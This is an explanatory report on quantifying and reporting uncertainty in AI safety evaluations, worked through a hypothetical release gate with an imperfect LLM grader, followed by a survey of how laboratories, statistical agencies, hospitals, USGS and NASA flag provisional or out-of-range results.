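### Correcting the grader's 8%

Let θ be the true share of harmful answers, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The grader flags an answer either because it is harmful and the grader catches it, or because it is harmless and the grader makes a mistake. The expected flagged rate p is therefore

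p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the release gate, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. By this estimate, 16 of the 400 answers were harmful. The grader caught about 13 of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the 384 harmless answers, or about 19, so more than half of its 32 flags were probably false alarms.

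*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the law of propagation to this formula. Different answers supplied the three inputs, so the covariances are zero, and the variance is

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of test prompts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful labelled answers.

| Input | Its own standard error | Effect of one point on the corrected rate | Contribution to the uncertainty | Share of the variance |
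|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, from 400 prompts | 1.4 points | 1.33 points | 1.8 points | 29% |
| Specificity, from 100 harmless answers | 2.2 points | 1.28 points | 2.8 points | 70% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 harmful answers | 4.0 points | 0.05 points | 0.2 points | Under 1% |

The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, which is 3.3 points. Sensitivity is the least certain of the three inputs but hardly affects the result, because only 4% of the answers are harmful. Specificity applies to the other 96%, so a small error in it adds or removes many false alarms.

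A simple 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of 4%, runs from −2.5% to 10.5%. A rate cannot be negative, so the developer would report 0% to 10.5%. The paper recommends a slightly different calculation that works better with small samples, which here gives 0% to about 10%. The data are therefore compatible both with a model that never gives a harmful answer and with one that does so at twice the permitted rate.

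The breakdown also shows that even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would fall only to 2.8 points. The developer could get the same improvement by splitting the original 200 labels into 180 harmless answers and 20 harmful ones instead of 100 of each. The paper proposes finding a good split by first labelling a pilot of about ten answers of each kind, then using the remaining labels where they reduce the interval most.

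### From an interval to a single bit

The gate outputs only pass or fail, so a corrected rate of 4% passes whether its standard error is 3.3 or 0.1 percentage points.

The law of propagation cannot describe the uncertainty of that bit. It replaces the function f with a straight line that has the same slope at the estimate, but a gate's output is constant on either side of the limit and jumps at the limit. At a harm rate of 4% the slope is zero, so the law would assign the decision no uncertainty.

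Monte Carlo simulation avoids the problem because it does not need a slope. The analyst describes each input with a probability distribution, draws one value from each, calculates the result and applies the gate, then repeats these steps many thousands of times. The share of runs on each side of the limit measures how uncertain the decision is. JCGM also recommends the method as a check on the law of propagation of uncertainty, and treats the simulation as the "gold standard" when the two disagree.

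We can get a rough answer for the release gate without simulation. The limit is 1 point, or 0.3 standard errors, above the estimate, and 38% of the area under a normal curve lies above that value. So there is about a 38% chance that the model's true rate exceeds the limit, even though the model passed the gate.

That curve also places 12% of its area below zero. A simulation can instead draw each input from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, with parameters equal to the two observed counts plus one (96 and 6 for specificity). Nearly a fifth of the draws still produce a negative harm rate, because their low specificity implies more false alarms than their flagged rate allows. Counting those draws as zero gives a little over a 30% chance that the true rate exceeds 5%, and discarding them gives just under 40%. The developer should state which method it used, but all of them show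 that the evidence for passing the model is weak.

The original gate compares the raw 8% with the limit and blocks the release. On the same figures, that decision has a 60% to 70% chance of being wrong. Passing the model would still carry a 30% to 40% chance of error, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistaken release would do.

The developer can also work out how the corrected gate would treat other models. JCGM distinguishes the consumer's risk, of accepting an item that fails the requirement, from the producer's risk, of rejecting one that meets it. Suppose the grader's true error rates match the measured ones, and the developer repeats the whole procedure with new prompts and labels for each model. A model with a true harm rate of 8% would pass about 19% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 2% would fail about 18% of the time. A reviewer who approves the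 procedure needs figures like these, which describe the gate, while an executive who signs off a release needs one like the 38%, which describes a single decision.

A report could read: "Pass. Corrected harm rate 4.0%, 95% interval 0% to 10%, limit 5%. Chance that the true rate exceeds the limit: 30% to 40%, depending on method." This takes little more space than the verdict alone, and a program can store the figures in separate fields.

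### Finding the input that flips the decision

A decision-flip analysis varies one input at a time across its plausible range to find the value at which the decision would change. The ranges below are 95% intervals calculated with Wilson's method, a standard method for proportions.

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Corrected harm rate across that range | Decision flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
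| Specificity | 95% | 88.8% to 97.8% | 0% to 7.5% | 95.8% |
| Flagged rate | 8% | 5.7% to 11.1% | 1.0% to 8.1% | 8.75% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 3.7% to 4.5% | 65% |

The decision depends most heavily on specificity. An error of less than one percentage point, about a third of its standard error, would be enough to turn the pass into a fail. If the grader had passed 96 of the 100 harmless answers instead of 95, the corrected rate would have been 5.3% and the model would have failed. A plausible error in the flagged rate could also change the decision, but no plausible value of sensitivity could.

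This analysis needs only a range for each input, so it is useful even when nobody trusts the distributions in a simulation. It also shows that the developer should have people label more harmless answers before anyone argues about the 5% limit or pays for more prompts. However, the analysis can miss decisions that flip only when two inputs change together.

The developer can also convert the limit instead of the score. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set out a pass-or-fail test for a model's failure rate that begins by translating the limit α into the grader's terms:

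α′ = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × α

For the release gate, α′ is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 8.75%, or 35 flagged answers out of 400. The model had 32, so the margin is three answers.

Feng and colleagues then place the burden of proof on the developer. Their test assumes that the model is unsafe and certifies it only if the flagged rate is so low that an unsafe model would rarely produce it. The critical value c is α′ less a margin for uncertainty about both the test and the grader:

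c = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ]

The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of certifying a model whose true harm rate is at or above the limit to at most 5%. With the developer's 400 prompts and 200 labels, c is 4.6%, so a model passes only if the grader flags at most 18 answers. But this grader would flag about 20 answers from a model that never did anything harmful, and such a model would pass less than half the time. The evaluation is therefore too small to certify any model reliably by this standard. With 4,000 prompts and 2,000 labelled harmless answers, c would rise to 7.6%, and a model with a true harm rate of 3% would usually pass.

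Feng and colleagues also found that every practical method they compared did worse than an ideal test that uses the grader's exact error rates. In the release gate, knowing those rates exactly would reduce the standard error from 3.3 points to 1.8. Their guarantee requires the labelled answers and the test answers to be independent samples from the same population. How much margin to require at a particular gate is a policy choice.

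### Error bars for AI evaluations

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought standard survey statistics to the testing of language models, including clustered standard errors. The usual formula for the standard error of an average score, the standard deviation divided by √n, assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one document or translations of one prompt, and a model tends to get a whole group right or wrong. The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

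SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over groups ( Σ within group (sᵢ − s̄) )² ]

where sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average. If the deviations within a group have the same sign, they reinforce one another and the standard error grows.

*Your AI Eval Isn’t a Test. It’s a Measurement* (2026) shows the size of the effect with a simulated set of 300 questions about 50 catalogue records, in which a faulty record tends to spoil all six questions that depend on it. Treating the questions as independent gave an accuracy interval of 67–77%. Allowing for the groups widened it to 63–80%, about what 113 independent questions would give. If the release gate's 400 prompts were 100 scenarios, each worded in four ways that always gave the same result, the standard error of the corrected rate would be 4.6 points instead of 3.3.

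Repeating the same questions has limited value for a similar reason. Another simulation in the article used 80 questions, and the uncertainty in overall accuracy fell from 4.6 points with one attempt per question to 2.1 with ten. With 30 attempts it was still 1.8, because the remaining uncertainty came from having only 80 questions.

The textbook interval also fails near 0% and 100%, where many safety test results fall. If a model answers all 50 questions correctly, the interval has zero width. The article's alternative starts from a mild prior assumption about accuracy and gives a range from 90% to 99.5%. The same problem arises when a harm test finds no failures in 50 attempts, so a gate that uses the textbook interval would treat a small clean test as conclusive.

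*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out that Miller's framework assumes the grader's verdicts are correct. Clustering corrects the width of an interval but cannot move its centre from 8% to 4%. The 2025 paper's method corrects the centre, but assumes instead that people can decide whether an answer is harmful, with any disagreements already resolved, and that the grader's error rates are the same on the test answers as on the labelled ones. The mix of harmful and harmless answers may differ between the two sets, so the developer can label 100 of each even though harmful answers are rare in practice.

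The assumption about error rates can fail when a developer reuses labels from another model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measures a grader's quality as J = Se + Sp − 1. The correction divides by J, so an error in the flagged rate grows by a third at J = 0.75, as in the release gate, and more than triples at J = 0.3. In a test the paper reports, Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, so the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

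Using one set of grader error rates for two models can reverse a comparison. In the biology questions, one such comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In the paper's simulations, a large enough difference in J made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. The paper therefore recommends labelling some answers from each model and reporting J with its interval, which reduces the saving from reusing labels. For the release gate, this means checking the grader on answers from the model awaiting release. If the grader's specificity on those answers is 97% instead of 95%, the decision changes.

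The result can also depend on which rate the limit refers to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two rates in *New Report*, its summary of the guidance in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it must allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without evidence that they differ on the wider population.

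The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, is appropriate for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The release gate's figures are based on treating the 400 prompts as a sample of similar prompts. If the limit applied only to the model's answers to those 400, the standard error would fall only from 3.3 points to 3.2, because most of the uncertainty is about the grader.

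The guidance also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together. In a simple version, the log-odds that model i answers question j correctly are

log[ pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ] = aᵢ − bⱼ

where aᵢ is the model's ability, and the difficulties bⱼ come from a normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates. Keller and colleagues applied this kind of model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to the simpler methods but narrower intervals.

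The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the questions, such as how their difficulty is distributed. NIST says evaluators can check some of these assumptions and should disclose them. The model can also expose problems in the test itself. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the labels the question writers assigned.

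Uncertainty is harder to carry through when several scores are combined. NIST's report on its ARIA pilot, an evaluation that merges many indicators into one index, lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the work still in development. An organisation that builds its own risk index from several tests should not assume that a standard tool already does this.

### Errors along a chain of tools

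Security teams have begun to link AI tools so that one finds flaws in software and the next repairs them. *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers usually test each tool alone and do not calculate how its errors affect the chain. It cites two earlier studies of software libraries that relied on automated tools without reporting uncertainty. Other researchers later found those studies' results to be largely incorrect.

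In their model, a detector finds a share of the flaws, called its recall, and a second tool repairs a share of those it receives. The repair rate for the whole chain is the product:

repair rate of the chain = recall × repair rate of the second tool

Their main case combines a detector with a published recall of 0.86 and a repair tool with a published success rate of 0.44. Even if both figures are exact, the chain repairs only 38% of the flaws, because the repair tool never receives the flaws that the detector misses.

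To represent uncertainty about the recall, the researchers collected 2,328 published recall values for AI detectors. The values ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74. The researchers then used probability bounds, a method for when an input's minimum, maximum and mean are known but its distribution is not. In the simulation, the repair rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.47, compared with the published 0.44.

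The 0.03 is a worst case rather than a forecast for this pair of tools. It is roughly 0.44 multiplied by 0.07, the lowest recall in the literature, but this detector's published recall was 0.86. The upper figure slightly exceeds the 0.44 that the formula allows with perfect detection, presumably because of random variation in the simulation. In a less alarming result from the paper, 50% to 67% of flaws remained when the simulation used a tool that repairs half of the flaws it receives, so the chain repaired at least a third. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same tool's repair rate as 0.03 to 0.50, so the two intervals seem to summarise the runs differently.

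Mezzi and colleagues also assume that the repair tool never breaks sound code and that the detector works equally well on repaired code. Both assumptions make the chain look better, and the researchers did not test a real one, so the simulated numbers do not measure how badly existing tools perform. The reason to calculate a result for the whole chain is the multiplication, which reduces 44% to 38% even before accounting for uncertainty.

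### Errors outside the calculation

JCGM warns that leaving out a significant source of uncertainty can lead to wrong pass-or-fail decisions. The standard error of 3.3 points covers only the uncertainty from the limited numbers of prompts and labelled answers. It leaves out labelling errors, for example. Suppose one of the five answers that the grader flagged and the human reviewer labelled "harmless" was actually harmful. Specificity would then be 95 out of 99 and sensitivity 81 out of 101, the corrected rate would rise to 5.2%, and the model would fail.

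The calculation also assumes that the grader is being used within its validity range. If the labels covered only short English answers, the formula would still produce an interval for long Korean answers. More English labels would narrow that interval without making it any more applicable to the Korean answers.

The formulas also cannot detect a test that measures the wrong thing. *Your AI Eval Isn't a Test. It's a Measurement* sets that question aside at the start. If the calculation leaves out an error, a developer who can justify a plausible range for it can include it as a Type B uncertainty. If nobody can justify a range, the report needs to state the gap in words or as a status, because an invented range would be another case of false precision.

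## Status codes for provisional data in other fields

Laboratories, statistical offices, hospitals and river surveys often have to release numbers before they finish checking them, and each field marks these numbers in its own way. The marks differ in what they mean, who may change them, and whether anyone revisits earlier decisions after a correction. A developer designing a status for the 8% at the release gate can learn from these systems' strengths and weaknesses.

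### Calibration labels and faulty instruments

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to label or code each instrument that needs calibration, so that users can readily see its calibration status or period of validity. The label is often a sticker with the dates of the last calibration and the next one due. Under the 2017 edition, whoever calibrates the instrument may not recommend a calibration interval on the certificate or label unless the customer has agreed to it. This makes sense, because how long a calibration lasts depends partly on how the customer treats the instrument.

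A laboratory must take an instrument out of service if someone has overloaded or mishandled it, or if it gives questionable results. The laboratory must isolate the instrument or clearly mark it, and nobody may use it again until a check shows that it works correctly. Isolation, such as locking a balance in a cupboard, prevents use even if nobody reads a warning.

The laboratory must also review its earlier work. Suppose it calibrates a balance on 1 March and finds on 1 September that the balance reads 0.5% high. The fault could have begun on any day in between, so six months of weighings are in doubt. The standard requires the laboratory to analyse the effect on those results, decide whether they are still acceptable and, where necessary, notify customers and recall the work. A sample that was recorded at 90% of a legal limit passes with or without the error. One that was recorded at 100.2%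 failed, but its true weight was about 99.7%, so the laboratory must issue a new report that identifies the change and refers to the original.

This search is possible only if the records show which balance weighed each sample. Similarly, a developer that found a fault in its AI grader would need to know which release decisions had relied on that version.

Programs can't easily use the information on a calibration sticker or paper certificate. Germany's national metrology institute has led the development of the Digital Calibration Certificate, which puts the same information in a structured XML file. One part identifies the instrument, the laboratory and the customer, and another contains the results, with separate fields for each value, its unit and its uncertainty. Software can therefore apply a correction without anyone retyping it. The file can also include comments and a copy for human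 readers.

A digital signature lets the recipient check who issued the certificate and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the instrument is still accurate or the calibration covers the planned use. If the laboratory later finds a mistake and issues a new certificate, the signature on the old file will still match its contents, so software that relies on a stored certificate also needs a way to check for replacements.

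### Observation codes in official statistics

SDMX, short for Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange, is a standard that central banks, statistical offices and international organisations use to send data to one another. It allows them to attach a status to each individual number. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, has such a field in its business statistics, alongside one for confidentiality. The current version of SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) contains 23 codes, and these ten bear most directly on calibration status:

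| Code | Name | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `A` | Normal value | No special qualification applies |
| `P` | Provisional value | The agency used its standard method but almost certainly expects a revision |
| `E` | Estimated value | The sending agency estimated the number, for example from partial data |
| `I` | Value imputed by a receiving agency | The recipient filled a gap |
| `F` | Forecast value | The number concerns the future |
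| `G` | Experimental value | Definitions or collection methods are still under development |
| `U` | Low reliability | The number exists, but users should know that its quality is low |
| `V` | Unvalidated value | The agency has not evaluated what the respondent sent |
| `_U` | Unknown | The status itself is not available |
| `X` | Observation status unavailable from external organisation | The number came from outside without a status |

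The other codes mark breaks in a series and differing definitions (`B`, `D`), strikes and exemptions (`S`, `J`), categories that include too much or too little (`K`, `W`, `R`), negligible values (`N`) and several kinds of missing value (`O`, `M`, `L`, `H`, `Q`).

The agency that produces a number normally sets its code, and upgrades a provisional number by resending it with a different code. Users can see the code, but it does not restrict what they may do with the number. `P` is narrower than the sense of "provisional" that matters for AI governance, because it implies that a revision is coming. The raw 8% at the release gate would not qualify for `P` if the developer had no plans to revisit it. `G` would fit better if the grading method were still under development, and `V` if nobody had checked the grader's output.

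SDMX acknowledges that the codes in the list represent different concepts and attributes this to practical and historical reasons. If a system allows only one code per number, an agency with a provisional figure of low reliability has to choose between `P` and `U`. Separate fields for the stage of checking and the quality of the evidence would avoid this.

The default status is a more serious weakness. If a dataset does not require a status and none is supplied, the recipient can assume `A`, so a number whose flag was lost in transit looks normal. The November 2025 version added `_U` and `X`, but they help only if somebody enters them. The Canadian questionnaire gives unknown answers a similarly favourable default.

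The list also has no code for a revised value. When a provisional figure changes and its code becomes `A`, the new entry does not show the change, so users have to compare versions themselves.

### Laboratory results that change after release

Hospitals need to track revisions more closely because a doctor may already have treated a patient based on the earlier result. HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health records, requires every observation recorded under its FHIR standard to have a status. HL7 defined eight status codes in a 2017 release, and its draft of the next major version adds a ninth, `appended`.

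| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `registered` | The record exists, but there is no result yet |
| `preliminary` | An early or interim result, which may be incomplete or unverified |
| `final` | The observation is complete |
| `amended` | Someone changed the observation after it was final |
| `corrected` | Someone changed it after it was final to fix an error |
| `appended` | Someone added information without changing the original result |
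| `cancelled` | Nobody started or completed the measurement |
| `entered-in-error` | Someone withdrew the observation after its final release |
| `unknown` | The source system does not know which status applies |

The laboratory or its software sets the status. According to HL7, a result remains `preliminary` until steps such as release and signing are complete, and then becomes `final`. A `final` result has therefore completed the laboratory's process but may still be wrong. A separate provenance record shows who took each step and when.

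A preliminary result is still usable. If an early blood culture shows bacteria, a doctor may start a broad antibiotic and switch to a more specific one once the laboratory identifies the species. The result's preliminary status helps the doctor choose a treatment that is easy to change.

The codes for later changes distinguish changes that need different responses. If a laboratory adds a comment to a potassium result, the treatment may still be right, but if the laboratory changes the result from 6.8 to 4.2 because of a damaged sample, somebody needs to review any treatment for high potassium. For a withdrawn result, HL7's *US Quality Core Implementation Guide* warns that people may already have acted on a record that should not exist. Keeping the record with the code `entered-in-error` lets a hospital look for decisions based on it, which would be harder if the laboratory had deleted it.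 The hospital still needs software or staff to find those decisions and alert the doctor.

FHIR also addresses the missing-flag problem by classing the status as a "modifier", a field that can change the meaning of the rest of the record and that receiving software may not ignore. A program that displays a potassium result but cannot interpret `entered-in-error` does not comply with the standard. A release gate could similarly reject any score whose status it cannot read.

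### Provisional river data

The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes near-real-time river data because people cannot wait months to learn that a river is rising. At many sites, a sensor records the water's height, and USGS converts it to a flow using a relationship it has established for that site. At a hypothetical site, the flow in cubic metres per second is 10 times the square of the height in metres, so a height of 2 metres gives a flow of 40. If ice downstream raises the water to 2.5 metres without changing the flow, the calculation gives 62.5, which is 56% too high even though the sensor read the height correctly.

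USGS's *Provisional Data Disclaimer* lists ice, log jams, algae, moving sediment and faulty equipment among the reasons a value may change. A harm rate calculated from the grader's 32 flags at the release gate may also change. Even if the count is exactly right, converting it to a harm rate depends on error rates measured under earlier conditions.

USGS marks these data as provisional or approved, with the codes `P` and `A` in its data files. USGS's *Provisional Data Statement* explains that software screens improbable values until someone can verify them, and that a later review, which draws on field inspections and measurements, may lead to substantial revisions. USGS typically finalises the data on its real-time water quality website about every 90 days, covering the previous 180 days. The State of Oregon also compares its flow records with those from nearby stations and with the weather,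 so it can spot a sensor that shows a flood during a dry week.

People may use provisional values but should not cite them until USGS has approved them. In an older notice, archived in 2008, USGS asked users to think carefully before relying on provisional values for public safety or costly business decisions. It now provides the data on condition that the government is not liable for damages. Unlike a laboratory, which can contact its customers, USGS cannot contact everyone who used a value it later revises, because anyone can download the data, so users have to check for revisions themselves.

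The code `A` at USGS means that staff have completed their review, but in SDMX it can simply mean that nobody supplied a code. A program that merged data from both sources and kept the letters without their definitions would treat the two codes as equivalent.

### Pedigree scores and their limits

A status such as `approved` shows that a check took place but gives little idea of how good the evidence was. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a fuller notation called NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the release gate, the numeral could be the corrected 4, the unit the percentage of harmful answers, and the spread the interval from 0% to 10%. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is, and can reflect sources of doubt that the interval leaves out, such as labelling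 errors.

The pedigree describes how somebody produced the number. Funtowicz and Ravetz scored it from 0 to 4 in four columns:

| Score | Theory | Data | Acceptance by peers | Agreement among colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experimental data | Total | All but cranks |
| 3 | Theory-based model | Historical or field data | High | All but rebels |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated data | Medium | Competing schools |
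| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guess | Low | Embryonic field |
| 0 | Definitions | Uneducated guess | None | No opinion |

A reviewer might score the corrected harm rate 1, 4, 2 and 2. The scores show at a glance that the developer collected real test data but has little theory connecting the test with harm in use, a weakness that an interval would not show.

The scores can suggest more precision than they have. The average here is 2.25, but a number derived by applying established theory to an educated guess could score 4, 1, 2 and 2, which has the same average, even though the two numbers need quite different improvements. Averaging also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 3 to 4, although the scores only rank the categories. CVSS drew the same objection for multiplying rankings. Another reviewer might also reasonably score the same evidence differently.

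Some users also convert the scores into numbers for calculations. The ecoinvent database, which supplies data for estimating the environmental effects of products, adapted the pedigree approach and converted its scores into uncertainty factors that experts originally set by judgement. An interval that includes these factors looks like a statistical result even though part of its width comes from opinion. Reporting the four scores separately, with a sentence of explanation for each, keeps the useful part of the pedigree and avoids most of this problem.

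### Crater and Columbia's last flight

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers used a program called Crater to assess the damage while the shuttle was in orbit.

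Crater predicts how deeply a piece of debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. It began as a 1966 equation for tiny meteoroids, which engineers later adapted to tiles:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρ_P are the debris's length, diameter and density. V is the debris's speed at right angles to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density.

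Engineers had tested Crater by firing projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches at single tiles. One estimate put the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest test projectile. Most of the other inputs, including speed and density, were within their limits, but the diameter was 6 inches and the limit was 2. The equation's size terms, (L/d)^0.45 × d, come to about 10.3 for a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches across, and 0.96 for a test cylinder 3 inches long and three-eighths of an inch across. At the same speed and density, the equation therefore predicts a hole about eleven times as deep for the larger cylinder, and nothing in its output shows that the foam is outside the tested range.

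In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had usually predicted deeper holes than they made, so engineers regarded it as conservative. For the foam, it predicted damage deeper than the tile's thickness. The engineers discounted this result, partly because of Crater's record in those tests and partly because the equation left out the tile's denser lower layer. But nobody had shown that Crater was conservative for debris of this size. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but did not consult the more experienced team that had previously done or overseen this work.

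The foam had in fact struck the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material. Analysts assessed the damage to that material with a similar equation, which earlier engineers had tested with ice. The analysis indicated that debris would penetrate at angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam struck at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate even at that angle. Managers never received a full account of the assumptions behind that judgement.

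On the morning of 24 January, the caveat about Crater weakened at each step:

| Step | What it conveyed about Crater's limits |
|---|---|
| Engineers' slide | The title referred to "Conservatism"; the last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests |
| Engineers' briefing at 7:00 | Large uncertainties remained, including the foam's size relative to Boeing's test data |
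| Spoken summary to senior managers at 8:00 | Crater was the "official evaluation tool"; there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, location and angle |
| The chair's restatement | No burn-through, so only a matter of repairs after landing |
| Official minutes | No mention of the foam strike |

The 8:00 summary mentioned uncertainty only about the inputs. It left out that Crater might be wrong even if every input was right. The engineers' briefing had taken 40 minutes, and the managers discussed the matter for about three minutes. The managers asked no technical questions. Mission control had told the crew the night before that there was no concern.

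A more prominent caveat might still not have changed the outcome. The engineers themselves had concluded that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight, and the managers received this reassuring answer without the main reason to doubt it. The managers had already turned down requests for pictures of the wing, which could have provided better evidence than Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for making engineers prove that a danger existed instead of requiring proof that the shuttle was safe.

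### NASA's rule for results outside the tested range

NASA responded with a standard for all kinds of models and simulations. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues explain in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that NASA's administrator set up a team to identify which of the Board's findings applied to the whole agency, and that the standard was one of the resulting measures. NASA approved the first full version in 2008.

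The current edition, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), lets analysts choose between keeping a model within its permitted uses and its verified and validated range, and attaching a warning, called a placard, to both the model and its results. The placard must state which type of limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this may have affected the results. For Crater, it might have read: "Outside tested range. Debris volume 1,920 cubic inches; tests covered up to 3. Effect on predicted depth unknown."

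Analysts must also give warnings directly to the decision-maker. The original standard required warnings in six areas, according to NASA (2010). The current edition requires them in eight, including violated assumptions, exceeded limits, error messages and known defects. Each warning must include at least a qualitative estimate of its effect. The report to the decision-maker must also give the uncertainty as a number or in words, or state clearly that no estimate is available. Without that statement, a blank field could mean either that the uncertainty is small or that nobody assessed it.

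The accompanying handbook (NASA, 2026) has a table for these caveats with a column for the "rationale for proceeding", so an analyst who reports a violated limit has to explain in the same row why the result is still worth using.

The standard would probably have kept Crater's limits visible on 24 January. It would not have corrected the engineers' judgement, because the same people who considered Crater conservative would have written the placard's assessment of how exceeding those limits affected the result. They might have written, in good faith but wrongly, that the true damage was likely to be less than predicted.

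The report must also rate the model and the particular results from 0 to 4, using eleven factors that include validation, the source of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty and technical review. *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, published by the engineering software company ESRD, objects that these ratings describe the maturity of a process and do not quantify the prediction error that matters to a decision. A project could follow an excellent procedure and still have a model whose predictions are off by half. The objection resembles the one made to NUSAP's pedigree scores.

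NASA requires analysts to report how far each rating falls short of the threshold that the project chose, but it sets no minimum ratings and leaves the decision to the people in charge. The standard is compulsory only where a programme, project or office directive cites it, although NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions.

NASA's standard defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters so that it agrees better with reference data. JCGM warns against confusing this kind of adjustment with calibration. If someone copies NASA's records into another system, a "calibrated" flag there could therefore mean either that somebody measured a model's errors or that somebody tuned the model to reduce them.

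### Whether people heed the flags

Direct evidence that status flags change decisions is scarce. One good example is the National Weather Service's *USGS Provisional Observed Hourly Streamflow Data*. The weather service wanted hourly river flows that USGS had partly corrected but not approved. It calculated daily averages from them and compared these by eye with the approved daily flows for the same periods. It also checked the data against rainfall and simple simulations. Here a technically skilled user responded sensibly to a known status, but we cannot tell from one case how often others do the same.

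Evidence from scientific publishing is less encouraging. A retraction notice is a status flag for a whole paper. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in the biomedical literature that cited papers after their retraction, and found that only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing authors may never have seen the notice, since a copy downloaded before the retraction would not include it. The figure therefore doesn't show how often people ignored a notice they had seen.

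These cases are a reason to prefer flags that have an effect even when nobody reads them, like ISO's rule on isolating a faulty instrument. For example, a gate that rejects scores with the status `unknown` works even if a manager misses a footnote.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

Many of these features don't require a reference standard. A developer can make the status field compulsory, as FHIR does, and treat an empty field as unknown instead of normal. It can describe out-of-range use, as NASA does, with a note such as "grader tested only on English answers; 60 of the 400 test answers are in Korean". It can keep withdrawn results on file and record which releases depended on each version of a grader, so that it can revisit those releases if it finds a fault in that version. Metadata formats made for AI could store most of these entries, though rules for combining several flags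 are a separate problem.

NASA already advises its staff to apply the standard to AI models that predict how a physical system will behave. It asks for evidence that the training data cover abnormal conditions and that the validation data are independent of the training data. But it warns that outsiders often cannot examine the training data, even for models whose weights are public, which may make evaluation difficult or impossible. NASA considers the standard less suitable for chatbots and other generative AI used to support modelling work. The parts on reporting limits therefore transfer to language models more easily than the ratings do.

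Upgrading a flag is harder. A laboratory can use a reference weight to find that its balance reads 0.5% high, and USGS staff can measure a river's flow directly. The closest equivalent for a harm rate is a set of answers labelled by people, but no physical standard defines "harmful", and two qualified reviewers may label the same answer differently. Developers could agree on a shared set of labels and treat them as correct by convention, as metrologists do with the standard acceleration of free fall. This would make different graders comparable, but it would not show that the labels correspond to harm outside the test. If the set became public, the graders it was meant to check could also be trained on it.

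Some AI decisions get a better answer later. An investigation may establish whether a banned customer was really attacking other people's computers, and a developer can compare such findings with the classifier's original scores. For a release, the better answer may come too late to matter, because the developer may have replaced the model before anyone has validated the grader on the model's answers. USGS, by contrast, measures rivers that are still there when it finishes its review.

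A provisional flag on an AI score should name who will check the score, against what and by when. If nobody can name these, SDMX's "experimental" is a more accurate label than "provisional", because no revision is planned. This is the case for Anthropic's estimate that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85% on CoBench.

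## Model cards, system cards and machine-readable evaluation records

Developers usually describe the limits of an AI test in the prose of a model card or a longer system card, where an automated gate cannot use them. Several organisations have therefore defined formats that store a score and its background in named fields. In the invented release gate example, a program could read from such a record that the corrected harm rate of 4% has an interval reaching 10%, and that the developer itself ran the test. It is much harder to record whether anyone has validated the grader for release decisions.

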